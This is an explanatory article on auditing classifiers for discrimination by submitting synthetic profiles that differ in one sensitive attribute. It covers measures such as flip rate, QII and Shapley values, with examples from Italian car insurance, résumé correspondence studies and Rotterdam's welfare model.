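# Black-box probing with synthetic profiles to find which sensitive features a classifier relies on

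## What changing one attribute at a time can show

Black-box probing with synthetic profiles tests whether an automated decision system depends on a characteristic such as sex, race or birthplace. A tester invents a description of a person, submits it, changes one characteristic, submits it again and compares the two results. The tester does not need to see the system's code or training data, so the method suits people who suspect a system of discriminating but can only fill in its forms and read its answers.

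When drivers in Italy request a car insurance quote, they identify themselves with a tax code that records where they were born, and they see only the resulting price. In AlgorithmWatch's *Costly birthplace*, a driver named Enwereuzor, who took the insurer Linear to court in 2012, explains why so few customers notice a problem: "they cannot assess it by themselves." Also in 2012, the Italian insurance supervisor and the national anti-discrimination office encouraged insurers to stop using birthplace and citizenship in their risk models. In *Algorithmic Audit of Italian Car Insurance*, Fabris, Carletti and colleagues (2021) compared the quotes that different drivers would get and found that birthplace and gender both had a direct and sizeable effect. In extreme cases, a driver born in Laos might pay 1,000 euros more than an otherwise identical driver born in Milan.

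A classifier is a program that uses information about a case to assign it to a category, such as "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers first compute a numerical score, such as the probability that a borrower will default, and then compare it with a decision threshold. In an example from the teaching material *Fairness I*, a bank refuses a loan when the predicted likelihood of default is above 30%. If changing the applicant's birthplace moves that likelihood from 12% to 25%, a tester who sees only decisions will notice nothing, because the loan is still approved, whereas a move from 29% to 31% turns the approval into a refusal. An insurance quote is easier to work with because the output is itself a number, so the tester can see changes that don't cross a threshold.

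A profile is the complete set of inputs the classifier receives about one person. A synthetic profile is one that the tester has invented or edited and that describes no real person. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race, age, disability or birthplace, that should not, or legally may not, affect a decision. A proxy is another input that carries information about a sensitive attribute, as language skill does for ethnic origin. The operator is the company or public body that runs the classifier.

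Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, define black-box access as the ability to query a system on inputs of the auditor's choice and observe the outputs, without knowing how the system produced them. An outsider may have less access than this, because a website may reject some inputs or show a decision without the score.

### The moving company

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) explains the logic with an invented moving company. The company makes hiring decisions with the help of a classifier that takes five inputs: age, gender, weight-lifting ability, marital status and education. Men in the example can lift more than women on average, and the classifier approves 20% of the women. To test whether gender is the reason, an analyst replaces the gender entry in every woman's profile with a random value and runs the profiles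 again. The number of approvals does not change. Randomizing lifting ability instead increases women's hiring by 20%, so lifting ability affects women's approvals by this classifier more than the gender field does.

The company's hiring figures alone could not have shown whether the classifier used applicants' sex. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply, and the company approves 20 of the women and 60 of the men. At least two different rules would produce those figures. Rule A approves anyone who can lift 40 kilograms, which 20 of the women and 60 of the men can do. Rule B ignores lifting and ranks applicants by education. The women and men are equally educated, but Rule B sets a higher bar for women, so 20 women pass, compared with 60 men.

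Now give each woman a gender drawn at random from the whole pool. Under rule A the same 20 women pass. Under rule B about half the women face the men's bar, which 60% of them clear, and the other half face the women's bar, which 20% clear, so approvals rise to about 40. Randomising lifting ability has the opposite pattern. In the whole pool 80 people out of 200 can lift 40 kilograms, so a woman with a randomly drawn lifting ability has a 40% chance of passing rule A, while rule B gives the same result as before. (The rise from 20% to 40% under rule A fits the original example, if its "20% increase" means percentage points.)

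| | Women approved | Men approved | Women approved, gender randomised | Women approved, lifting randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A: lifting ability | 20% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Rule B: education, higher bar for women | 20% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

A comparison of real men and real women can supply only the first two columns, which are identical. Among real applicants, gender and lifting ability go together, so comparing women with men also means comparing weaker lifters with stronger ones. Drawing one input at random, independently of the others, breaks that link. Whether a classifier relies on gender or on lifting ability also matters legally, because, as Datta and colleagues note, a company accused of discrimination might defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

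A tester can also use an attribute flip, which changes one sensitive attribute to a chosen value instead of a random one and keeps everything else fixed. If the tester marks every woman's profile "male", approvals under rule B go from 20 to 60, since no profile keeps its old value by chance. A flip detects direct reliance, which means that the output depends on the sensitive attribute itself when all other inputs stay the same.

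With synthetic profiles, the tester writes every input and knows which one changed, at least as long as the operator does not add data of its own. Statistical adjustment of real people's records is less reliable. An analyst can compare men and women with equal education, experience and so on, and attribute the remaining gap to gender, but the records rarely contain everything the decision maker saw, so the gap may come from something missing. *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, adds that the other columns in a rich enough dataset can together reconstruct the sensitive attribute, so adjusting for all of them may hide a real effect.

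If changing an attribute in one profile doesn't change the result, that is only weak evidence that the classifier ignores the attribute. Datta and colleagues describe a classifier that gives a positive result only to people who are both old and on a high income. For a young person on a low income, changing either age or income alone makes no difference, although the classifier depends on both. This is common in practice. They trained a classifier on a standard dataset of personal attributes and incomes and examined 19,537 people in it. For more than half of them, changing any one input alone had no effect on the result. Testers therefore need many profiles, preferably including some near the classifier's decision threshold.

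If a classifier always gives the same output for the same profile, a single pair of profiles that differ only in the sensitive attribute but get different outputs shows that the classifier used the attribute, as *Fairness I* points out. But even a thousand pairs with matching outputs don't show that it never uses the attribute, because changing the attribute could still change the output for an untested profile.

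### Testing people before testing software

Researchers used this method on human decision makers long before they used it on programs. In an audit study, testers who are similar except for one attribute, such as race, approach the same seller or employer and record how each fares. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered such studies in the 1970s to learn how minority buyers and renters fared in the housing market. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a well-known study, published in 1995, in which Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers in pairs to bargain at about 150 car dealerships. The testers were all between 28 and 32, had similar schooling, wore similar clothes, arrived in similar rented cars and followed a script. Black men still received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did.

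Two people, however, always differ in more than one attribute. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, list the weaknesses of matched testers. Training cannot remove every difference between the two testers in a pair. The testers know the purpose of the study and may unintentionally behave in ways that produce the result they expect. They are also expensive, so a study has few pairs, and one badly matched pair can largely determine its findings.

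Their own experiment used written applications instead of testers, a design known as a correspondence study that researchers in Britain had used since around 1970. They answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés, adapted from those of real job seekers, and randomly gave each résumé a white-sounding or African-American-sounding name. They searched Massachusetts birth records for names much more frequent in one group than in the other, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the records but which many people did not hear that way. Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, and those with African-American-sounding names 6.45%. Because the names were assigned at random, the gap could only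 come from them.

Each employer received up to four different résumés, two with each kind of name, because sending the same résumé under two names would have exposed the experiment. Later accounts, including *Testing discrimination in practice*, describe the résumés slightly inaccurately as identical pairs that differed only in the name. The comparison is fair on average over thousands of résumés because of the randomisation, but it is weak evidence about any single employer. About 88% of advertisements showed equal treatment, mostly because 83% produced no callback for anyone. When an employer called one applicant with a white-sounding name and no one else, the name may have decided it, or the résumé may have been better.

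### What software makes easier and harder

An auditor can submit the same résumé to a program twice, once under the name Emily and once under the name Lakisha. If the program keeps no record of earlier submissions, the first answer does not affect the second, so each profile provides its own comparison. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) regard this as a real change in what a court could learn. An expert can test how the decision about any candidate would have differed if some feature had been different. Nobody can meaningfully ask a hiring manager the same question, because the manager may lie or may honestly not know. Cen and Alur note that testing a firm's human recruiters this way would also be impractical, since an auditor would have to gather everyone involved, give them a stack of applications and hope that they behaved as they do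 on an ordinary day.

Cen and Alur also say that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system behaves in practice. That seems right for an auditor who queries the deployed model with the operator's cooperation, but it is too optimistic for an outsider. When researchers used invented guest accounts to test for racial discrimination on Airbnb, the company's bot detection began shutting the accounts down, and the study covered five cities, fewer than planned. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention a worse possibility, that a platform quietly treats suspected bots differently and the tester measures that treatment instead of how the platform treats real users. Many platforms also forbid fake accounts in their terms of service.

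A recruiter who reads that a 19-year-old has twenty years of experience will notice the contradiction, but a classifier will usually return a score, which the tester may mistake for a finding about age. The classifier's output may also be only one step in a process in which people make the final decision. Kleinberg and colleagues make their optimism conditional on rules that require operators to keep the model and its training data and make them available for examination. They warn that without such rules, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

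### Blindness and equal outcomes

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan interpret most audit studies as tests of blindness, that is, whether the decision maker directly uses the sensitive attribute. A résumé can only suggest race through a name, and critics have asked whether employers in Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment noticed the names at all, or reacted to the social class they associated with them. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked the social class explanation against data on mothers' education and found little support for it, but the debate has continued. A form with a field marked "gender" avoids some of this ambiguity because the tester knows exactly which input changed. However, the result applies only to that field, so a classifier can pass the test while relying on gender cues elsewhere in the profile.

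A system can be blind to an attribute and still produce unequal outcomes between groups. Rule A at the moving company is blind to gender but approves three times as many men as women. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) observe that models in lending, medicine and criminal justice rarely take protected traits as explicit inputs. Audits therefore typically find, correctly, that race had no direct effect, but the decisions may still harm one group without good reason. Their legal example is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. The company required a high school diploma for promotion, which shut out many Black employees and had little to do with how well anyone did the job. Changing the race on an employee's file would have revealed nothing. Conversely, a system can make outcomes more equal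 by not being blind. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a college where applicants of one race get weaker letters from their teachers. An algorithm that sees race can correct for those letters and bring outcomes closer together, but the correction would make it fail a test of blindness.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan find this kind of test less common in audits of algorithms than in audits of people, since developers generally design systems to be blind to sensitive attributes. The Italian insurance quotes are a reason to run it anyway. Regulators had asked insurers to leave birthplace out, and it took a comparison of otherwise identical drivers to show that prices still depended on it.

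A probe of this kind runs roughly as follows:

1. Choose the sensitive attribute and the output to watch, and decide beforehand how large a change would matter.
2. Assemble a varied set of base profiles, including some near the decision threshold.
3. Copy each profile and flip the attribute. Change other fields only where the copy would otherwise be impossible, as when "is a parent" and "number of children" must agree.
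4. Check the copies for combinations that no real person would have, and repair or discard them.
5. Submit some profiles twice without any change, to measure how much the output varies by itself (the noise floor).
6. Submit the originals and the flipped copies in random order, and record every input, output and time.
7. Compare each original with its copy. Count how often the decision changed (the flip rate), average the change in the score where one is visible (the score shift), and set both against the noise floor.
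8. Report the result as direct reliance, or no detected reliance, on that attribute for profiles like those tested.

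## Choosing a measure of reliance

After an attribute flip, a tester has two outputs for every profile and needs some way to turn several hundred such pairs into a number. The common measures can give very different numbers for the same classifier. To see why, take a lender that scores applicants on three yes-or-no fields, counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0:

$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times \text{high income} + 0.3 \times \text{employed} + 0.25 \times \text{citizen}$$

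The lender approves a loan at a score of 0.6 or more. Citizenship is the sensitive attribute.

| Applicant | Score as non-citizen | Score as citizen | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, employed | 0.80 | 1.05 | Approve either way |
| High income, unemployed | 0.50 | 0.75 | Approve only if a citizen |
| Low income, employed | 0.30 | 0.55 | Refuse either way |
| Low income, unemployed | 0 | 0.25 | Refuse either way |

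Citizenship adds the same number of points for everyone, but it decides the outcome only for people with a high income and no job.

### Score shift and flip rate

A tester who can see scores can start with the mean score shift. Let $x_i^0$ be the $i$-th profile marked "non-citizen", $x_i^1$ the same profile marked "citizen", and $s(x)$ the score of profile $x$. For $n$ profiles,

$$\text{mean score shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(x_i^1) - s(x_i^0)\right]$$

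This is the average number of points that citizenship is worth. For the toy lender, it is 0.25 for any mix of profiles, because the score is a plain sum. If citizenship counted only for unemployed applicants, the average would depend on the share of profiles with unemployed applicants.

The flip rate needs only the decision. Let $d(x)$ be 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

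$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[d(x_i^1) \neq d(x_i^0)\right]$$

$$\text{signed flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[d(x_i^1) - d(x_i^0)\right]$$

The unsigned version is the share of profiles whose decision changes at all. The signed version subtracts lost approvals from gained ones, so it equals the approval rate with everyone marked "citizen" minus the approval rate with everyone marked "non-citizen". For the toy lender, both versions are 25% if the four types of applicant are equally common, and 4% if people with a high income and no job make up 4% of the profiles. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, lists the unsigned version as the "Unfairness Score", and several recent papers call it the counterfactual flip rate.

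A tester who sees the scores and knows the threshold can work out which decisions flip, since a decision changes exactly when the threshold falls between the two scores. The scores can't be worked out from the decisions, so Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) collected both in *AgentFairBench*. They had language models act as recruiters, lenders and triage staff, and asked for a yes-or-no decision and a graded score on each invented profile. In four of their hiring tests, they found that the name had a small but consistent effect, between 0.16 and 0.31 times the standard deviation between repeated calls, and that white men's names scored lowest.

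An earlier version of *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) measured what fraction of a person's score comes from the sensitive attribute. This fraction was a poor guide to which decisions flipped. Given one decision that flips and one that doesn't, it ranked the flipped one higher only 26.5% of the time, worse than the 50% expected by chance. The size of the score shift ranked the flipped one higher 96.3% of the time on the same data.

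The toy lender shows that the fraction can be a misleading measure of reliance. For a citizen with a low income and no job, the entire score comes from citizenship, but the lender still refuses the loan. Citizenship contributes only a third of the score for a citizen with a high income and no job, yet the lender would refuse the loan without it. The toy lender also gives reason for caution about the 96.3%. The shift is 0.25 for all four types, so its size can't predict whose decision will flip. Shift size presumably worked well in the hiring data because shifts there varied a lot between candidates. Whether a decision flips depends on both the shift and the score's distance from the threshold.

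Systems that rank people complicate this, because whether someone makes a shortlist also depends on the other candidates. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) test a model that ranks résumés against a job description. They treat the shortlist cutoff as the decision and also track how many places a candidate moves. On an example set of 100 invented candidates and nine kinds of demographic cue, score shifts and shortlist retention stayed within tolerance for every cue, while the measure of rank movement and a measure of ranking quality gave some borderline results. One borderline result was for the neutral résumés, which carried no cue, so a borderline result on these measures isn't necessarily caused by a sensitive attribute.

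### The weighting of profiles

The flip rates of 25% and 4% describe the same lender. They differ only in how often the tester submits each type of applicant, so the weighting of the profiles is part of the measure. A tester who submitted only high-income, unemployed applicants would get a flip rate of 100%.

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, settle the weighting by counting every possible input once. Their tool Themis computes a causal discrimination score. If $K$ is the set of all possible inputs,

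$$\text{causal discrimination score} = \frac{\text{number of } k \in K \text{ for which some } k' \text{ gives } d(k') \neq d(k)}{\text{number of inputs in } K}$$

where $k'$ must match $k$ in everything except the attribute under test. The toy lender has eight possible inputs. Two of them, the high-income unemployed citizen and the high-income unemployed non-citizen, have a counterpart with a different decision, so the score is 25% no matter who applies for loans. Themis estimates the score from a random sample of inputs, because a real form has far too many combinations to try.

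The same calculation on a chosen population, such as a bank's own customers, gives what Galhotra and colleagues call apparent discrimination. If 4% of those customers have a high income and no job, the apparent discrimination is 4%. The name is a little misleading, since the 4% is as real as the 25%. A restricted population can mask discrimination, as Galhotra and colleagues warn, if it includes nobody whose decision would flip. Counting every input equally has the opposite problem, because a combination that no applicant has ever had counts as much as the most common one.

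Which weighting to use depends on the purpose. A tester who wants to know whether the classifier uses citizenship at all should concentrate on profiles near the threshold. A regulator who wants to know how many people are affected needs the proportions found among real applicants. One set of submissions can serve both purposes if the tester gives each profile a weight $w_i$:

$$\text{weighted flip rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}\left[d(x_i^1) \neq d(x_i^0)\right]}{\sum_i w_i}$$

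Suppose that 70 of 100 submitted profiles have a high income and no job, and that the classifier's decision flips for only those 70. The raw flip rate is 70%. If weighting the profiles to match the real applicants gives those 70 a total weight of 0.04 and the other 30 a total of 0.96, the weighted flip rate is 4%. Weighting requires knowing the real proportions, which an outsider often has to guess from public statistics.

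The flip rate also depends on where the operator puts the threshold. If the toy lender lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5, high-income unemployed applicants get loans with or without citizenship. Low-income employed applicants flip instead, because they score 0.30 as non-citizens and 0.55 as citizens. If they are 40% of applicants, the flip rate rises from 4% to 40%, although citizenship still adds 0.25 to the score. A tester comparing two versions of a system should therefore compare scores as well as flips when scores are available.

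### Replacing the attribute with a random draw

Datta and colleagues replace an attribute with a random value, as in their example of the moving company. Their name for the resulting family of measures is Quantitative Input Influence, or QII, and the version for a single input is unary QII. The general definition is

$$\text{QII}(a) = Q(X) - Q(X \text{ with attribute } a \text{ redrawn})$$

Here $X$ is a person from the population, the new value comes from the attribute's own distribution in that population, and $Q$ is whatever quantity the tester cares about, such as the approval rate for women. For an overall measure of reliance, they use the probability that the redraw changes the decision a person actually received:

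$$\text{average unary QII} = P\left(d(X \text{ with } a \text{ redrawn}) \neq d(X)\right)$$

If half of the toy lender's applicants are citizens in every income and employment group, redrawing a person's citizenship leaves it unchanged half the time. Only decisions about high-income unemployed applicants can flip, so if the four groups are equally common, the average QII is half of 25%, or 12.5%. If high-income unemployed applicants make up 4% of the total, the average QII is 2%.

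Unlike the flip rate, QII therefore depends on how varied the attribute is in the population. If 90% of applicants are citizens, a redraw changes someone's citizenship only 18% of the time ($2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1$), and QII falls from 12.5% to 4.5%, even though non-citizens are no better off. This is a serious drawback for a tester concerned about a small minority, because QII shrinks with the size of the group. QII is better suited to comparing how much the decisions in a given population depend on each field.

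| Measure | What it measures | Output needed | Four types equally common | Flipping type is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score shift | Average change in score after a flip | Score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Flip rate | Share of submitted profiles whose decision changes | Decision | 25% | 4% |
| Signed flip rate | Approvals gained minus approvals lost | Decision | 25% | 4% |
| Causal discrimination score | Share of all possible inputs that some other value would flip | Decision | 25% | 25% |
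| Average unary QII | Chance that a random redraw changes a person's decision | Decision, plus the attribute's distribution | 12.5% | 2% |

All of these are zero if the attribute is not an input and the tester changes nothing else. Ordinary statistical association can still be nonzero in that case. Datta and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers on census income data, one with gender as an input and one without. For logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted inputs, removing gender reduced the correlation between gender and predicted income only from 0.218 to 0.215. The average QII of gender fell from 0.036 to exactly zero.

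The tester's ability to invent profiles also matters. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2017) discusses an earlier measure that counts flips using only pairs of records already in a dataset that differ in a single feature and in the outcome. On the paper's dataset of 12,156 photographs of faces, every feature had zero influence under this measure, because no two photographs differed in just one pixel.

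### Attributes with many values

Citizenship in the toy lender is a yes-or-no field, which keeps the measures close together, but birthplace or nationality can have a hundred values. Suppose the lender has a nationality field with ten values, nine of which earn the 0.25 points and one of which earns nothing. The four applicant types are again equally common.

- A flip between two of the nine favoured nationalities never changes a decision, so its flip rate is 0%.
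- A flip between the tenth nationality and any other has a flip rate of 25%.
- Averaged over all 45 possible pairs of nationalities, the flip rate is 5%, since only nine of the pairs include the tenth.
- The causal discrimination score is 25%, because for every high-income unemployed applicant some other nationality would change the decision.
- If 1% of applicants have the tenth nationality, average unary QII is about 0.5%.

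A tester who tries only a couple of nationalities could easily report 0%. Averaging over many pairs dilutes the effect, and QII dilutes it further. For a field like this, testers should report each value against a common reference before computing any average.

The causal discrimination score avoids the dilution, since one harmful value is enough for a profile to count, but this also makes it unreliable when the system's answers vary by chance. Suppose a system approves a certain profile 90% of the time, whatever name is on it. Two submissions under two names will disagree 18% of the time. Six submissions under six names will include at least one disagreement 47% of the time, because there are more chances for a refusal. A tester who compared that 47% with the 18% disagreement between two identical profiles would wrongly conclude that the system discriminates by name.

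Morla and colleagues made this mistake with scores in an earlier draft of their paper. They divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups by the gap between two repeated runs, got about 2.4, and took this for a substantial disparity. They later showed that bell-shaped random variation alone would give an expected ratio of 2.25.

### Effects that cancel out

In a variant of the toy lender, citizenship adds 0.25 points for applicants with a job and deducts 0.25 for those without one, and the threshold is 0.5. If the four applicant types are equally common, the mean score shift and the signed flip rate are both zero. But the unsigned flip rate is 50%, because changing citizenship changes the decision for two of the four types. Low-income employed applicants get a loan only if they are citizens (scoring 0.55 rather than 0.30), and high-income unemployed applicants get one only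 if they are not (0.50 rather than 0.25).

Galhotra and colleagues found something like this in a real program. They tested 20 programs trained on financial data, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. One of the 12 was a decision tree designed not to discriminate by gender. Across all possible inputs, its rates of positive decisions for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points, yet switching gender changed the decision for 11.27% of inputs. When every input counts equally and the attribute has two values, the first figure is the size of the signed flip rate and the second is the unsigned flip rate. So switching from one gender to the other must have helped about 5.9% of profiles and hurt about 5.4%, and these effects nearly cancelled out in the signed rate.

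These figures are estimates from random samples, so small differences between them mean little. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the exact group difference can never exceed the exact causal score, but in their results the estimated group difference sometimes does. For gender in one program, the group difference is 8.90% and the causal score is 7.20%. The gap between 0.52% and 11.27% is much too large to be sampling error.

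The unsigned rate has its own weakness when a system sometimes gives different answers to the same profile. Suppose a system approves an applicant 50% of the time when marked "non-citizen" and 60% of the time when marked "citizen". One submission of each kind will disagree 50% of the time. Two identical submissions will disagree 50% of the time for the non-citizen and 48% for the citizen, which gives an average noise floor of 49%. Citizenship raises the chance of approval by ten percentage points, and the signed rate would be the full ten, but the unsigned rate is only one point above the noise floor. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of language models making clinical decisions, points out that this excess grows with the square of the effect, so a flip rate no higher than the noise floor is not evidence of no effect.

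A tester therefore needs both measures, and the easiest way to report them is to give gains and losses separately. *FlipTest* (2019), a black-box method that pairs people from two groups mathematically instead of editing a single field, lists the people whose outcome changes in each direction, known as flipsets. Two flipsets of similar size produce almost no difference between group averages, but comparing their members can show, for instance, that one contains mostly employed people and the other mostly unemployed people. For scores, the mean absolute shift serves the same purpose as the unsigned flip rate and is just as sensitive to random variation.

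### Fields that matter together

Single flips can also miss an attribute that appears in more than one input field. A system might receive an applicant's nationality from both the application form and a population register, and reject the application if either field is "foreign". If a tester takes a foreign applicant and changes only the form field to "domestic", the system still rejects the application because of the register field. Changing only the register field gives the same result. Neither flip reveals that nationality alone decides the case, but changing both fields turns the rejection into an approval.

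The direction of the flip matters here. If the tester starts with a domestic applicant and marks one field "foreign", the system rejects the application at once. Testing flips in both directions is therefore an easy precaution, although a profile whose two nationality fields disagree may trigger an error check instead of an ordinary decision.

Themis can measure joint effects because its score also works for a set of attributes. An input counts if some combination of new values for those attributes changes the decision. For the decision tree above, Galhotra and colleagues report 11.2% for gender, 36.6% for race and 52.5% for the two together. The first two add up to 47.8%, so for at least 4.7% of inputs, the decision must change only when both attributes do. Changing one attribute at a time would have revealed little discrimination in another program, which made no attempt to avoid it. Race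 alone scored 0.05% and country alone less than 5%, but the two together scored 98.1%.

A set of attributes can score high without joint effects, because adding an attribute gives more ways to change the decision and so can't lower the score. When marital status is added to gender and race, the decision tree's score reaches 77.2%. Galhotra and colleagues interpret this as severe discrimination within subgroups, hidden by the overall figure for gender. But marital status alone scores 36.1%, and the three single scores add up to 83.9%, so the 77.2% is more ambiguous than they suggest. The comparison for gender and race is better evidence of joint effects.

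Datta and colleagues similarly extend QII to sets by redrawing all the fields in a set $S$ together from their joint distribution, so two nationality fields that agree among real people still agree after the redraw. Let $v(S)$ be the probability that this changes a given person's decision. Suppose half of all applicants are foreign, and consider a foreign applicant. Redrawing either nationality field alone never changes the decision, so $v$ is 0 for each field. Redrawing both gives "domestic" half the time, which changes the decision, so $v$ is 0.5 for the pair.

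How much of the 0.5 belongs to each field? Datta and colleagues use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing what a group of players earns together. Imagine redrawing the fields one after another in a random order and crediting each field with the change in $v$ at the moment its turn comes. A field's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With $n$ fields, for field $i$,

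$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

where $|S|$ is the number of fields in $S$. If the form field goes first, it gets 0 and the register field gets 0.5. If the register field goes first, it is the other way round. Each field averages 0.25, and the single flips' false impression of no influence is gone.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total influence among the fields that meets three conditions: fields with the same effect get equal shares, the shares add up to the total, and a field that contributes more in every combination never gets a smaller share. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier to predict arrests from survey data. It predicted that one Black man had an arrest record, although he had no history of drug use or smoking. The Shapley values showed that race, birth year and gender were the main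 reasons for the prediction.

The method requires many queries. A form with 13 fields, like the census data, has 8,192 possible sets of fields, and each set needs many random draws. In practice, testers sample sets and draws at random. With 37,000 samples on their own computer, Datta and colleagues needed 1.1 seconds to compute average unary QII on one type of classifier and 9.3 seconds for one person's Shapley values. On a slower type, these took about 5 minutes and 42 minutes. A website that accepts one profile per second would take more than ten hours to answer 37,000 submissions. Sliwinski and colleagues name two major drawbacks of the method. It needs heavy computation, and it requires answers for combinations that occur nowhere in the data, such as pregnant men in medical records.

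An auditor who already suspects the two nationality fields does not need Shapley averaging, because changing both together takes only one extra submission per profile. Shapley averaging is worth the extra work when nobody knows which fields work together. Even then, if ten fields all record nationality, each may get a tenth of the total and look unimportant, so the auditor should group them before calculating, or at least add up their shares afterward.

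### Discrimination clusters

All the measures so far either record whether a profile flipped or average the shifts. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, instead count how many different results one person could get. They keep a profile's other fields fixed, try every combination of the protected attributes, and divide the range of scores from 0 to 1 into bands 0.05 wide. If the scores fall into $k$ different bands, the classifier is $k$-discriminant for that profile. An ordinary discriminatory pair is the case $k = 2$. At $k = 10$, otherwise identical loan applicants could get ten clearly different probabilities of approval depending on their protected attributes.

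Their tool, HyFair, searches for the profiles with the highest $k$. A mathematical solver first finds a profile with at least two distinct outcomes, or proves that none exists. A random search then explores other profiles from there, usually keeping those with a higher $k$ but sometimes accepting a lower one to avoid getting stuck. On one small neural network trained on census data, the search found an average of 2,245 discriminatory profiles per run, of which only 3.8 reached the maximum of 19 bands. A count of discriminatory pairs would not have singled out those few profiles, which are an obvious place for a developer to start.

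The count and the maximum can also move in opposite directions. When Akash and colleagues retrained this network on examples of its own discrimination, the number of discriminatory profiles found fell from 2,245 to 1,244, but the maximum rose from 19 bands to 20. A developer who tracked only the count would have recorded an improvement. The researchers saw the same pattern in several other networks.

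But $k$ measures variety, not harm. If a profile scores 0.02 for one group and 0.98 for every other, $k$ is only 2, even though the difference is close to the maximum. For a yes-or-no attribute, such as citizenship in the toy lender, $k$ can never exceed 2. It therefore makes sense to report the gap between the highest and lowest scores alongside $k$. The 2,245 profiles also can't be used to estimate how common discrimination is, because the search was designed to find bad cases.

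A black-box tester can use part of the method. Counting the bands for one profile requires only the scores from submitting it once with each combination of protected attributes, or 90 submissions for this network. The random search also needs only queries. But the solver needs the network's weights, so a tester without them cannot obtain the proof that no discriminatory pair exists.

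## Building and editing the profiles: the Rotterdam welfare model

The tester starts with base profiles, which are complete descriptions of people before the tester changes the sensitive attribute. The flip rate depends on which profiles the tester submits. To create them, the tester can copy real records, draw from a statistical model fitted to real records, join public datasets, pick random values or write typical cases by hand. These options require very different amounts of knowledge about the system and the people it classifies.

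### Where base profiles come from

Real records are the best starting point for anyone who can get them. Their fields fit together in ways a tester might never think of, and after an attribute flip, the other fields still describe a real person. If the records are a fair sample of the people the system handles, the flip rate needs no reweighting. However, the records are personal data that usually only the operator holds, and a file of past cases may be a poor sample of current ones.

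A statistical generator learns from real records how each field is distributed and how the fields vary together, then draws new profiles with similar characteristics. The tester can generate as many profiles as needed and share them more freely than the original records. But fitting the generator requires real records, and it will reproduce whatever was unrepresentative about them.

Filling in profiles with random values requires the least knowledge, because the tester only has to know which fields the system reads and what values each one accepts. Themis, the tool by Galhotra and colleagues, samples its inputs this way. Random profiles can include combinations that no dataset contains, so they are useful for finding out whether a classifier depends on a feature at all. But most of them don't describe a possible person. The welfare model that the city of Rotterdam used until 2021 had nine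 yes-or-no fields for the district where a person lived. Only nine of the 512 possible combinations place the person in exactly one district, so over 98% of random profiles would place them in none or in several.

Hand-made cases suit a tester who knows more about the people affected than about the data. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, obtained the source code of two versions of the algorithm that scores recipients of French family benefits, covering 2010 to 2018. Its *CAF* explains that the group used "profile-types" to present what the algorithm does, and published how it built them and their limitations. Readers can grasp such cases easily, but a handful of them can't show how many real people a system treats the same way. Cnaf, the national family benefits fund, introduced a new model in January 2026 and offers its source code on its website, so outsiders may be able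 to try the same approach on the current version.

For classifiers that read free text, a language model can also write the profiles, which brings problems of its own.

### Joining separate datasets

Sometimes no single dataset has all the fields a tester needs. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, give the example of a bank that knows its applicants' occupations, savings and loan outcomes but not their race. A census, on the other hand, records race and occupation but not savings. Occupation appears in both, so a tester can use it to join them:

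$$p(\text{outcome, savings, occupation, race}) = p(\text{occupation}) \times p(\text{outcome, savings} \mid \text{occupation}) \times p(\text{race} \mid \text{occupation})$$

To create one person, the tester draws an occupation, say clerk. The tester then takes the loan outcome and savings from a random clerk in the bank's data, and the race from a random clerk in the census.

Ramineni and colleagues try three versions of this idea. In the first, they average each occupation's share across the two datasets. In the second, they keep the bank's own shares. In the third, they assume that everyone belongs to one of several hidden types and that all the fields are independent within a type. An algorithm then estimates the types from both datasets.

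The formula assumes that race and savings are independent within each occupation. Suppose half of all clerks are white, 80% of white clerks and 40% of other clerks have high savings, and the bank lends only to people with high savings. The real approval rates for the two groups of clerks differ by 40 percentage points. In the joined data, 60% of clerks in each group have high savings, so the difference disappears. The joined data can therefore make a classifier look fairer than it is.

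To see how much this matters, Ramineni and colleagues took three complete datasets: US census income records, criminal defendants scored by the American risk tool COMPAS, and German credit records. They set aside 30% of each as a real test set and split the rest into two tables that shared one column, with the protected attributes in one table. They trained classifiers on the other table, generated joined data from both, and compared fairness measures on the joined data with the same measures on the real test set.

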